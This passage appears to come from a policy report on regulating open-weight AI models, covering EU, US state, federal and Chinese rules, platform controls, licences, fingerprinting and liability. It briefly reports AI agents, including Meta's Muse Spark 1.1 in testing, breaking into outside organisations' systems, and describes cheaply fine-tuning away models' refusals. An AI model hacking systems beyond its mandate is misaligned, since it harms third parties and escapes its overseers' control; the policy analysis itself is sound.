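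A cheap screening test could spare most small developers a worst-case study. The auditor would remove the model's refusals and compare its abilities in biology and hacking with those of the strongest models already public. A model far below them would not need the study. For a derivative model, the auditor could compare it with its parent instead, so a hospital that adapts an open model to medical notes would only have to show that it hadn't made the model much better at something dangerous.

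The exemption from a worst-case audit should depend on what the model can do, not on the size of the company. A five-person firm can download a very capable model and make it better at hacking for a small fraction of the original training cost. An exemption based on size would leave out the kind of release that the audit should catch.

Public compute pools could help firms like this one by setting aside GPU-hours for audits. O'Brien and colleagues ran their tampering experiments on Isambard, a British academic computing cluster, so there is some precedent. The operator would need to approve such tests in advance, as with other sensitive research.

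## Legal duties to test, disclose and report

Adversarial tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss are still mostly voluntary. EU law requires developers to test the largest open-weight models, while California and New York mainly require big developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The US federal government reviews closed models by agreement and has so far left out open ones. China requires companies to assess AI services before offering them to the public, but a developer that only uploads weights may not be offering a service.

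### The EU's relief for open-source models

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model, its term for a foundation model, on the European market, even for free. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. BLOOM, which took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, would have qualified.

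Developers who publish a model as open source are exempt from some of the Act's duties. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most capable models and could do harm on a large scale.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
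| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

Only two duties apply to every developer, and both concern training data. Published weights don't help an author find out whether the developer trained on a particular book.

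To get the relief, a developer must publish the weights, describe the model's architecture and use, and license the model so that anyone can use, change and share it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or if, like Meta's Llama licences, it imposes extra terms on companies with very many users. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 might not qualify either, because it requires the largest companies to pass a security review before selling access. The guidelines allow some restrictions on dangerous uses, but this one depends on a company's revenue.

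### Above 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on the model's abilities or reach.

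Developers of these models must test them, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it meets the same legal duties by other means.

The code's safety chapter requires developers to look at four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation. By the time they release a model, developers must send a safety report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They generally must involve outside evaluators, and their tests should draw out at least as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could. For open weights, that should mean fine-tuning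 the model to be dangerous, as OpenAI did. The code therefore comes closer than any other legal instrument to requiring a worst-case audit.

Some of the other duties fit open weights poorly. The code requires a first incident report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within as many as 15 days for some other serious harms. The developer of an open model has no logs of other people's use, so it will often learn of such incidents from the news or the police, if at all. The code does stop requiring security measures for weights once the developer makes them public, since those precautions would then be pointless.

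The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) gives figures of €35 million or 7%, but these are the Act's maximum for banned uses of AI. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which would remove the official copy of an open model but not other copies.

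Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. The Office also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The channel could be useful for open-weight models, because a company that adapts a model may notice a fault that the original developer cannot see.

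The best-known cases so far concern closed models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office asked the two companies about incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 4 December, the Cypriot news agency ΚΥΠΕ, citing Bloomberg, reported that both companies were likely to face EU investigations (*Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, 2026). Nobody yet knows how strictly the Office will treat a developer of open weights. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

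### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including their later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The law does not exempt open weights, since its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model.

Every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Their release reports have to summarise their risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part. These larger developers can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they break their own plan, hide an incident or make false statements about the risks.

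SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people could already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This is a kind of marginal-risk test, but with a stricter baseline than developers often use. A developer can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that an earlier open model gives them too, so successive releases can't gradually raise the baseline.

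New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, and it covers developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds. But it gives them less time to report an incident than California does and allows larger fines for repeat violations.

| | EU, systemic-risk models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | 10^26 FLOP; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million |
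| Main duty at release | Test the model, reduce risks and send in a safety report | Follow a published plan and summarise the risk assessment | Much the same as California |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

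Neither California nor New York sets a level of danger at which a developer must keep its weights private. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed that rule. A company can write a weak plan, follow it and publish its weights. The fines are also small relative to large companies' revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, California's maximum fine is 0.01% of revenue, compared with 3% in the EU. The laws probably have more effect by putting a company's promises on record, so that employees, journalists and courts can compare them with what the company did.

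California's AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold, so it reaches many more developers than laws that do. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must publish a summary of its training data, but the law does not require safety tests. It also covers people who substantially modify such a system, including by fine-tuning.

More states may pass similar laws, or Congress may override the state laws. Illinois's legislature passed a frontier-safety bill in May 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that OpenAI wants a federal law to replace the state ones, while Anthropic opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strong.

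### Washington's voluntary review

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, recommended monitoring the risks and keeping the option to restrict open weights later. Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists the evidence that NTIA wanted the government to collect, including how long open models take to match closed ones. Britain's AISI now publishes this lag for hacking, but NTIA didn't specify how short or long it should be before the government acts. The Trump administration went further in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which had a section on encouraging open models.

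On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets developers submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before release. The administration had considered making reviews mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*. 高 notes that the order rules out using the framework as a basis for compulsory licensing. A model's hacking ability determines whether the order covers it, but the test is classified. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

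Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. It covered only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, and didn't clearly define either, according to Axios' *Scoop*. It also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. At the same meeting, officials said they might add open models later (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*).

A week later, a White House official told WIRED that this would happen within months, according to 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026). Open models would join the framework once they matched Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials worried that buyers would trust closed models with government approval and avoid open ones without it, and that a 30-day test would slow developers down.

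The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the choice of models as unknown. Kimi K3.1 Pro now appears to meet the standard the official described, since AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking. But its developer is Chinese and has little reason to cooperate. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that American companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

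MacCarthy's best example against excluding open models from the review involves two Meta models. During testing, the closed Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would exempt it from the review. MacCarthy also rejects the objection that reviewing open models is pointless because users can remove their safeguards. People can remove safeguards from closed models too, and nobody treats that as a reason to exclude them. This is a good argument for including open models, but only if the government tests copies without safeguards.

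The federal framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before they are released, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A company might therefore have to report an incident to California but have no federal process for reporting it to the public.

### The export directive of June 2026

Ten days after signing the voluntary order, the administration used a compulsory power. On 12 June, BIS, the export control agency, ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a possible way to get around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the first US use of export controls against an AI model. By 1 July, the government had reversed the ban on Fable 5.

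The directive worked because Anthropic had kept the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that users anywhere could download and run themselves. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that controls like the directive push foreign customers towards Chinese open models, because a service that can disappear overnight is risky to build on.

Published weights were already outside US export controls before the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Under long-standing rules, technology that anyone can obtain without restriction generally counts as "published" and can be sent abroad without a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule would also have exempted published weights, while requiring licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Gomes gives two reasons for the exemption: governments can't meaningfully control weights after publication,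 and American courts have treated computer code as speech.

However, weights that a developer is about to publish are not yet public. BIS might try to stop a release by sending the developer a directive like the one Anthropic received. BIS hasn't tested this power, and a developer would probably challenge it in court.

### Openness and security in China

China's leaders support open models, but they have not promised to allow every release. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for stronger awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and security. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also give equal weight to development and security.

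China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. More than 700 models had registered by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The Cyberspace Administration of China can fine or suspend a provider that breaks the rules. Under 2024 guidance, providers should ask their models at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. Many of the questions concern matters such as political content and discrimination, so a pass is poor evidence of whether a model could help with hacking or biological weapons.

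The 2023 rules don't cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Moonshot therefore needs approval for its Chinese chatbot, but the rules don't clearly require it to have weights checked before uploading them to a foreign site. Non-binding standards guidance from September 2025 deals with open models more directly, warning that their defects can spread to other products and that criminals can use them to train malicious versions.

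Webster points out that even without a clear rule, the Chinese government could stop a model's release by legal or other means, so it evidently didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models win China customers and goodwill abroad. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because China already monitors its internet closely, but thinks hacking against Chinese interests could change it. If so, an attack might lead to a policy change with little warning for foreign companies that rely on Chinese models.

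### One release under all these rules

Suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of $200 million publishes a coding model in February 2027. The model has 700 billion weights but uses only 60 billion of them for each token, a common design that saves computation. The company trains it on 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight for each token, that takes:

6 × (6 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

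| Rule | Does it apply? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with no open-source relief | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents and document its work |
| California SB 53 | No: too little compute | Nothing |
| California AB 2013 | Yes | Publish a summary of the training data |
| New York RAISE Act | No: too little compute and revenue | Nothing |
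| US voluntary review | No, while it excludes open models | Nothing |
| US export controls | Not after publication | Nothing |
| Chinese registration | Only for a public service in China | Nothing, unless it runs that service itself |

The EU therefore imposes nearly all the duties on this Californian company. The company could try to avoid them by excluding the EU in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European firm that built the model into a product anyway could become responsible as the model's provider, and would then have to test a model it hadn't trained.

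Small changes to the example produce very different duties. If the company trained on 25 trillion tokens, using about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the EU would require only a copyright policy and a data summary, provided the company's licence qualified. The model might still be almost as good at hacking. With ten times the original compute, the company would have to publish SB 53's short release report, but its revenue would still be too low for the safety plan requirement to apply.

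Suppose five people download the model and fine-tune it to attack networks. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for this model is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A small fine-tuning run of about 10^19 FLOP would use hundreds of thousands of times less. The five would therefore have no duty under these laws to test their modified model, but if they offered it to Californians, they would have to publish a summary of the training data.

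### Compute thresholds and capability tests

Compute is a rough guide to a model's ability. Legislators use it because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can check it against invoices and hardware records. The EU, California and New York all rely on it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

A fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP in 2026 will take about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2029. New models with that ability would fall below the American threshold soon after 2026 and be close to the European one by 2029. A compute threshold also misses narrow biological models and fine-tuning that takes little compute. The size tiers of public compute pools miss such fine-tuning too.

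Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger, but they cost more, and a developer that tests halfheartedly can get a reassuringly low score. They can also leave companies unsure whether a law applies to them, as in the American framework, where the benchmark is classified and companies have no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". There is good reason to keep test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train a model to fail them, but much less reason to hide the subjects covered or the score that triggers a review.

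Compute thresholds and screening tests work best together. A compute threshold can identify developers who should test every new model thoroughly. Below the threshold, a cheap screening test on a copy of the model without safeguards could identify other developers who should owe the full duties. The EU could move toward this approach without a new law, because the Commission can already designate models below 10^25 FLOP. In California, a state department must review the legal definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to change them.

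### Are weights speech?

A law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a challenge in the United States under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping someone from publishing before a court has found the publication unlawful.

An essay on the legal site Lawfare makes the broad case for First Amendment protection, arguing that language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and model it. The government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which means showing that it has a compelling reason for a restriction and that no milder measure would do. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also relies on the public's right to receive information and on developers' editorial control. American courts began to extend protection to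 published source code in the 1990s, in disputes over encryption software.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that weights differ from source code because programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a chatbot's answer often isn't a message from any person, since it can express an opinion that nobody at the developer holds. It accepts that some AI laws could still violate the First Amendment.

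The reply seems stronger for a rule aimed at what weights can do. A court could accept that publishing weights has some expressive value, for example to researchers, and still apply a more lenient test, as one federal appeals court did in 2001 with a program for unlocking DVDs. A rule against weights that produce political opinions the government dislikes would be much harder to defend. But no court has settled the question for weights, and winning on it might not be enough for the government. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet still classifies restrictions on open release as a prior restraint.

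Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, therefore recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for an answer. The Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965, in a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the law didn't protect it. For weights, a regulator might get 30 days to test a model. To block publication for longer, it would have to convince a judge that the model was dangerous, with secret evidence heard in private where necessary.

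The current American framework would do badly by this standard if it became compulsory, because its criteria are secret and it names no single responsible office. Duties to test a model and disclose the results are easier to defend, since the developer can still publish the model. Disclosure duties may raise their own free-speech problem because they compel a company to speak, but courts usually accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product.

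## What can still be controlled after weights are public

Free-speech law limits what the US government can do before a developer publishes weights. After publication, control passes to the companies that store the weights, run them for customers, build products on them or rent out chips. Each can refuse to do so, but none can control a copy on somebody's own machine.

### From the download outward

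Suppose someone downloads an open model that is good at hacking, trains away its refusals, and uploads the altered copy to a hosting platform so that others can use it. Removing the refusals can be cheap. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites an estimate of $4,400 for cutting the refusal rate of the newest open model by Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, from about 95% to 3–6%.

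The platform can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint. It can also run the model and count refusals. A low count is weak evidence of bad intent, because security researchers sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse, and honest developers often publish versions that have had no refusal training.

The uploader's description of the model can be more useful. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop with GitHub, gives the example of models tailored to make sexual images of people without their consent. A platform can ban these models under its own content rules without deciding how dangerous the weights are in general.

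Automatic removal would also catch many legitimate models. Suppose a platform tests 100,000 altered models, 1,000 of which are meant for harm. If its test catches 90% of the harmful models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the platform would remove 900 harmful models and 4,950 harmless ones. It would do better to hide a flagged model from search, ask the uploader about it and have a person decide whether to remove it, with a right of appeal. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* similarly proposes that platforms delist, restrict or remove models repeatedly linked to documented misuse.

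An uploader banned from a platform can move to a foreign site or share the files directly, and the platform can then no longer count the model's downloads or receive complaints about it. Platforms therefore have a reason to remove only models that are clearly built for harm. What the law should require of platforms, and when they should be liable, is a separate question.

A company that hosts an open model for customers has much the same controls as the developer of a closed one. But several hosts may sell access to the same model, so a host that spends money on checks can lose customers to one that doesn't. A common minimum standard would reduce this problem, at least among hosts in the same country.

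Where a model runs can affect how investigators and companies respond to a crime. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and another committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. If a company was running the model for the attacker, it could have had logs to give investigators and an account to close, but neither would have existed if the attacker ran the model privately.

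Firms that build products on open models can choose a safer version, add filters suited to the product and let customers report abuse. These measures apply only to the firm's own customers. Someone who wants the model without the filters can download it and run it on rented chips, or may be able to run a compressed copy on a computer they already own. A chip provider can check who the customer is, but usually can't tell a harmful job from a harmless one.

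### What licences and use policies can do

A licence gives people permission to use a model and pass it on, while an acceptable-use policy lists things they may not do with it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, published in August 2026, examined how common these documents are among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January. It recorded each model's licence and any use policy, and searched the model card, the page that describes the model, for safety terms drawn from a US government risk framework.

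| What the researchers found | Models out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| An explicit licence | 425 |
| Safety-specific fields in the card | 376 |
| A permissive open-source licence | 307 |
| An acceptable-use policy | 106 |

The last figure leaves out Alibaba's use policy for its Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500. The researchers didn't count the policy because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Counting it would raise the total from 106 to 202. Leaving it out is defensible, since a policy that users never see is unlikely to change what they do.

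The count of safety fields probably makes the cards look better than they are, because many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or the conditions under which the safeguards fail. The amount of safety documentation depended mostly on the developer and was practically unrelated to the number of downloads, so popularity doesn't seem to push developers to document their models better. The study covers only the most popular models, so it provides little evidence about the many obscure derivatives.

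Even a clear use policy may not be binding. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covered 223 of the models, lets people use and alter a model without accepting any terms. A separate policy that forbids some of those uses conflicts with the permission the licence already gives. Apertus, the Swiss public model, has both an Apache 2.0 licence and a separate policy of this kind. American courts are also sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had notice of them.

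Open-source licences rely on the owner's copyright. Copyright generally requires a human author, and no court has settled whether model weights qualify for it. If they don't, a developer may have no claim against someone who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to a contract.

Restrictions carry over to derivative models only if the licence requires it. BLOOM's licence requires anyone who passes on the model, or a version of it, to impose the same limits on the next user. The Apache licence places no such duty on someone who adapts a model. Some derivatives come under more than one set of terms. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training other developers' models on its own model's answers, so the distilled models are covered by both the MIT licence and the terms of the models DeepSeek started from.

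It is less clear whether a model trained only on another model's answers counts as a derivative. Developers often train models on such answers and rarely disclose this in a standard way. The study calls this a "hidden heritage problem" because someone adapting the model can't tell where its behaviour came from.

The researchers propose rewriting the Apache licence for models to include the use policy and explicit rules for training on a model's answers. This would fix the conflict between the licence and the policy, but a developer would still have to discover a violation and sue, perhaps in another country. The researchers accept this limitation and suggest requiring people to acknowledge the safety information before they download a model. That would give honest users fair notice and make it harder for violators to claim they never saw the terms, though it would hardly slow down a criminal.

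One objection to disclosure rules is that they cost a lot and achieve little, as research on privacy notices and nutrition labels suggests. One reply is that the readers of model cards are mostly technical people who can use the information. This reply is persuasive for a company choosing a model, but less so for a hobbyist.

### Marks and fingerprints

A developer can digitally sign its model files so that anyone can check who published them and whether they have changed. A hospital, for example, can check the signature to avoid using a tampered copy. But after any change to the files, the signature no longer matches, so it can't show that a fine-tuned version came from the original.

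An investigator with the weights of two models can compare them to check whether one was derived from the other, since light fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values. Heavier retraining makes the comparison harder, and distillation defeats it because the new model need not share any weights with the old one. A developer can also train in a fingerprint, such as an unusual answer to a secret question, that would identify the model even when it can only be queried through an interface, though people with the weights can try to train the fingerprint out.

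Watermarks mark a model's output rather than the model. The operator of a closed text model can add one by slightly favouring certain words as the model writes, in a pattern that software can detect later. Someone running an open model can skip that step. The experts at the 2024 workshop concluded that building a text watermark into the weights was not technically feasible at the time, and that no robust method existed for text from closed models either. They thought watermarks for images, audio and video were more promising, according to Partnership on AI.

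These tools are therefore most useful between parties that want to know what they are using. A buyer could use a signed record that stays with a model through each adaptation to check which models it descends from, but a criminal who removes a model's safeguards will also remove the record.

### What the House committees found

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026. They had spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, drawing on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool.

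Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. An assistant built on one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use Chinese models, since neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

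Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees put Chinese models at 41% of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models. But one company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated system may download the same model every night.

Anysphere's case was the hardest for outsiders to detect. The company built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Cursor's customers could have known which company they were buying from without knowing whose model they were using.

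The committees' 12 recommendations include an American programme to develop competitive open-weight models, systematic evaluation of Chinese ones, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product and their origins. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

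The chairmen compare Chinese AI with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They argue that models could be worse because people can rename and adapt them. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. Three companies are too few to show how dependent the whole economy is on these models, and the committees called them illustrative.

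How much a recommendation helps depends on which risk it addresses. The committees worry about dependence on China, hidden faults in Chinese models and, separately, the hacking abilities of models that anyone can now download. They acknowledge that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the chance that user data will go directly to China, but the model could still behave badly. They cite research that found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects, which is a good reason to test a model before using it in a power station. But barring Airbnb from using Qwen would not stop a criminal from using it.

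### Limits on what governments buy

Governments have the most control where they are the customer, because they can demand information as a condition of sale. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wants Congress to extend the ban to all AI from foreign adversaries through the No Adversarial AI Act. Newsday reported that the bill would require a federal council to first identify the systems concerned, and would allow exceptions for research and counterterrorism.

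Other proposals would restrict what federal agencies can buy or use. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, which would stop federal agencies from buying software built on restricted Chinese models. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It would also cover models "substantially derived" from them through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression. In the House, Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed tying Pentagon contracts to an AI bill of materials.

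The word "substantially" will be hard to apply. Composer 2 seems to be covered, since Anysphere started from Moonshot's weights. But suppose an American developer trains a new model on a trillion tokens, one billion of which are answers from Qwen, a Chinese model. Those answers are only 0.1% of the data, but they could have a large effect if they were all used in the last stage of training. A contractor might not know about them, because the supplier of the data might not have recorded its source. Requiring perfect knowledge would mostly punish firms that try to answer honestly, so Congress could start by requiring contractors to name the weights they started from, which they should know, and to disclose any training on other models' answers that they have records of.

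### Where export controls still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if applied at the right points. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic targeted one such point and chip controls target another, but neither can recall a file that people have already copied.

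Putting a company on the US Entity List restricts what American suppliers can export to it, but can have little effect on what it releases. Zhipu is on the list and still published one of the strongest open models for hacking. The listing may have made training slower or more expensive, but it gave the US no power to stop people from downloading the model. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Washington seemed certain to list more Chinese companies. As of mid-October, it had not done so in response to the distillation allegations, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou.

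American developers can make distillation harder by limiting what users can extract from their closed models. In October, Anthropic reported that new restrictions had cut the reasoning text available for copying by 90 to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It acknowledged that these measures cost revenue and could disrupt legitimate users, and warned that copying would shift to other companies unless they adopted similar defences. Even if the measures work, they affect only future open models.

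Just Security points out that applying export controls directly to open weights would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy the core of open access. The result would resemble the gated downloads that some developers already use, and would be just as vulnerable to a single leak. Another Just Security article questions whether a strategy of controlling access to key technologies still makes sense when open models circulate freely.

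### What a ban would require

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would involve and whether a government could implement it. The answers depend largely on which act the ban would forbid.

| Forbidden act | What enforcement would need | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | A rule for domestic developers that survives a challenge in court | Releases by foreign developers |
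| Hosting weights | Platforms that can recognise altered copies | Foreign sites and direct sharing |
| Selling products built on them | Suppliers that know and disclose their base models | Hidden base models and firms' internal use |
| Having or running them | Searches of private computers | Most people who already have a copy |

The first three bans would mainly affect organisations that have an address, customers and lawyers. Only the fourth is aimed at people who run models at home, and enforcing it would require surveillance that few democracies would accept. A narrow ban on hosting or selling models made for a specific crime, such as producing child sexual abuse images, is much easier to justify and enforce than a general ban on open weights.

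China could restrict supply more effectively than the US could restrict demand, because the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. Uren reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. Such a rule could stop new releases abroad, but people who had downloaded older models could keep using them.

### Cost and local control

Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese models because it would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. It compares such a ban with US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. Narrower rules can have some of the same effects. CTB with Zhou Zhou suggests that a software company with a few federal customers may drop Chinese models from all its products because maintaining two versions costs more. Supporters of the rules might welcome that, but small firms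 would pay more for a substitute. The committees admit that American developers don't yet offer an equally good model at the same price.

Users also value a copy that nobody can switch off. The industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted adds that open weights let organisations keep control of their data. The June directive strengthened this argument. Lawfare describes a lasting loss of trust among users abroad, and notes that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open weights to "control their fate".

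A separate Lawfare article reports that Malaysia has described Chinese open models as "something you can control", and warns that the free weights are a way to sell the expensive chips, cloud services and other equipment that go with them. A government that runs a Chinese model on its own machines can keep using it if relations with Beijing deteriorate, but it would still need to find security fixes, replacement hardware and eventually a newer model elsewhere.

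## Who pays when shared compute or an open model is misused

Nobody can control every copy of an open model, so some misuse will succeed and somebody will bear the loss. A criminal court can punish the attacker, but victims who want compensation mostly depend on civil liability, the law that decides when one person must pay for harm to another.

Suppose a criminal obtains 5,000 GPU-hours from a public compute pool by describing a project on customer-service software. The criminal downloads a version of an open-weight model that a hobbyist has already altered to remove its refusals, spends 70 GPU-hours training it to attack networks, and copies the weights to a home computer. The criminal then uses the model to break into a hospital group's systems and lock its records. The group loses $9 million in repairs and cancelled work. A patient whose operation is delayed suffers a lasting injury,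 for which a court would award $1 million.

### Five possible defendants

| Defendant | Part in the attack | Main obstacle to a claim | Able to pay $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Carried it out | Finding the person and the money | Probably not |
| Adapter (the hobbyist) | Removed the refusals and uploaded the result | May be anonymous or abroad | Probably not |
| Hosting platform | Stored the adapted model | Legal protection for other people's uploads | Yes, if it is large |
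| Developer | Published the original weights | Two people altered the model before the attack | Depends on the company |
| Pool operator | Supplied the chips | The criminal lied, and the operator may have immunity | Yes, with public money or insurance |

The claim against the criminal is the easiest to win because the attack was deliberate and illegal, but it may be worth very little. If the police recover only $50,000, or 0.5% of the victims' losses, the victims will look for someone with more money to sue.

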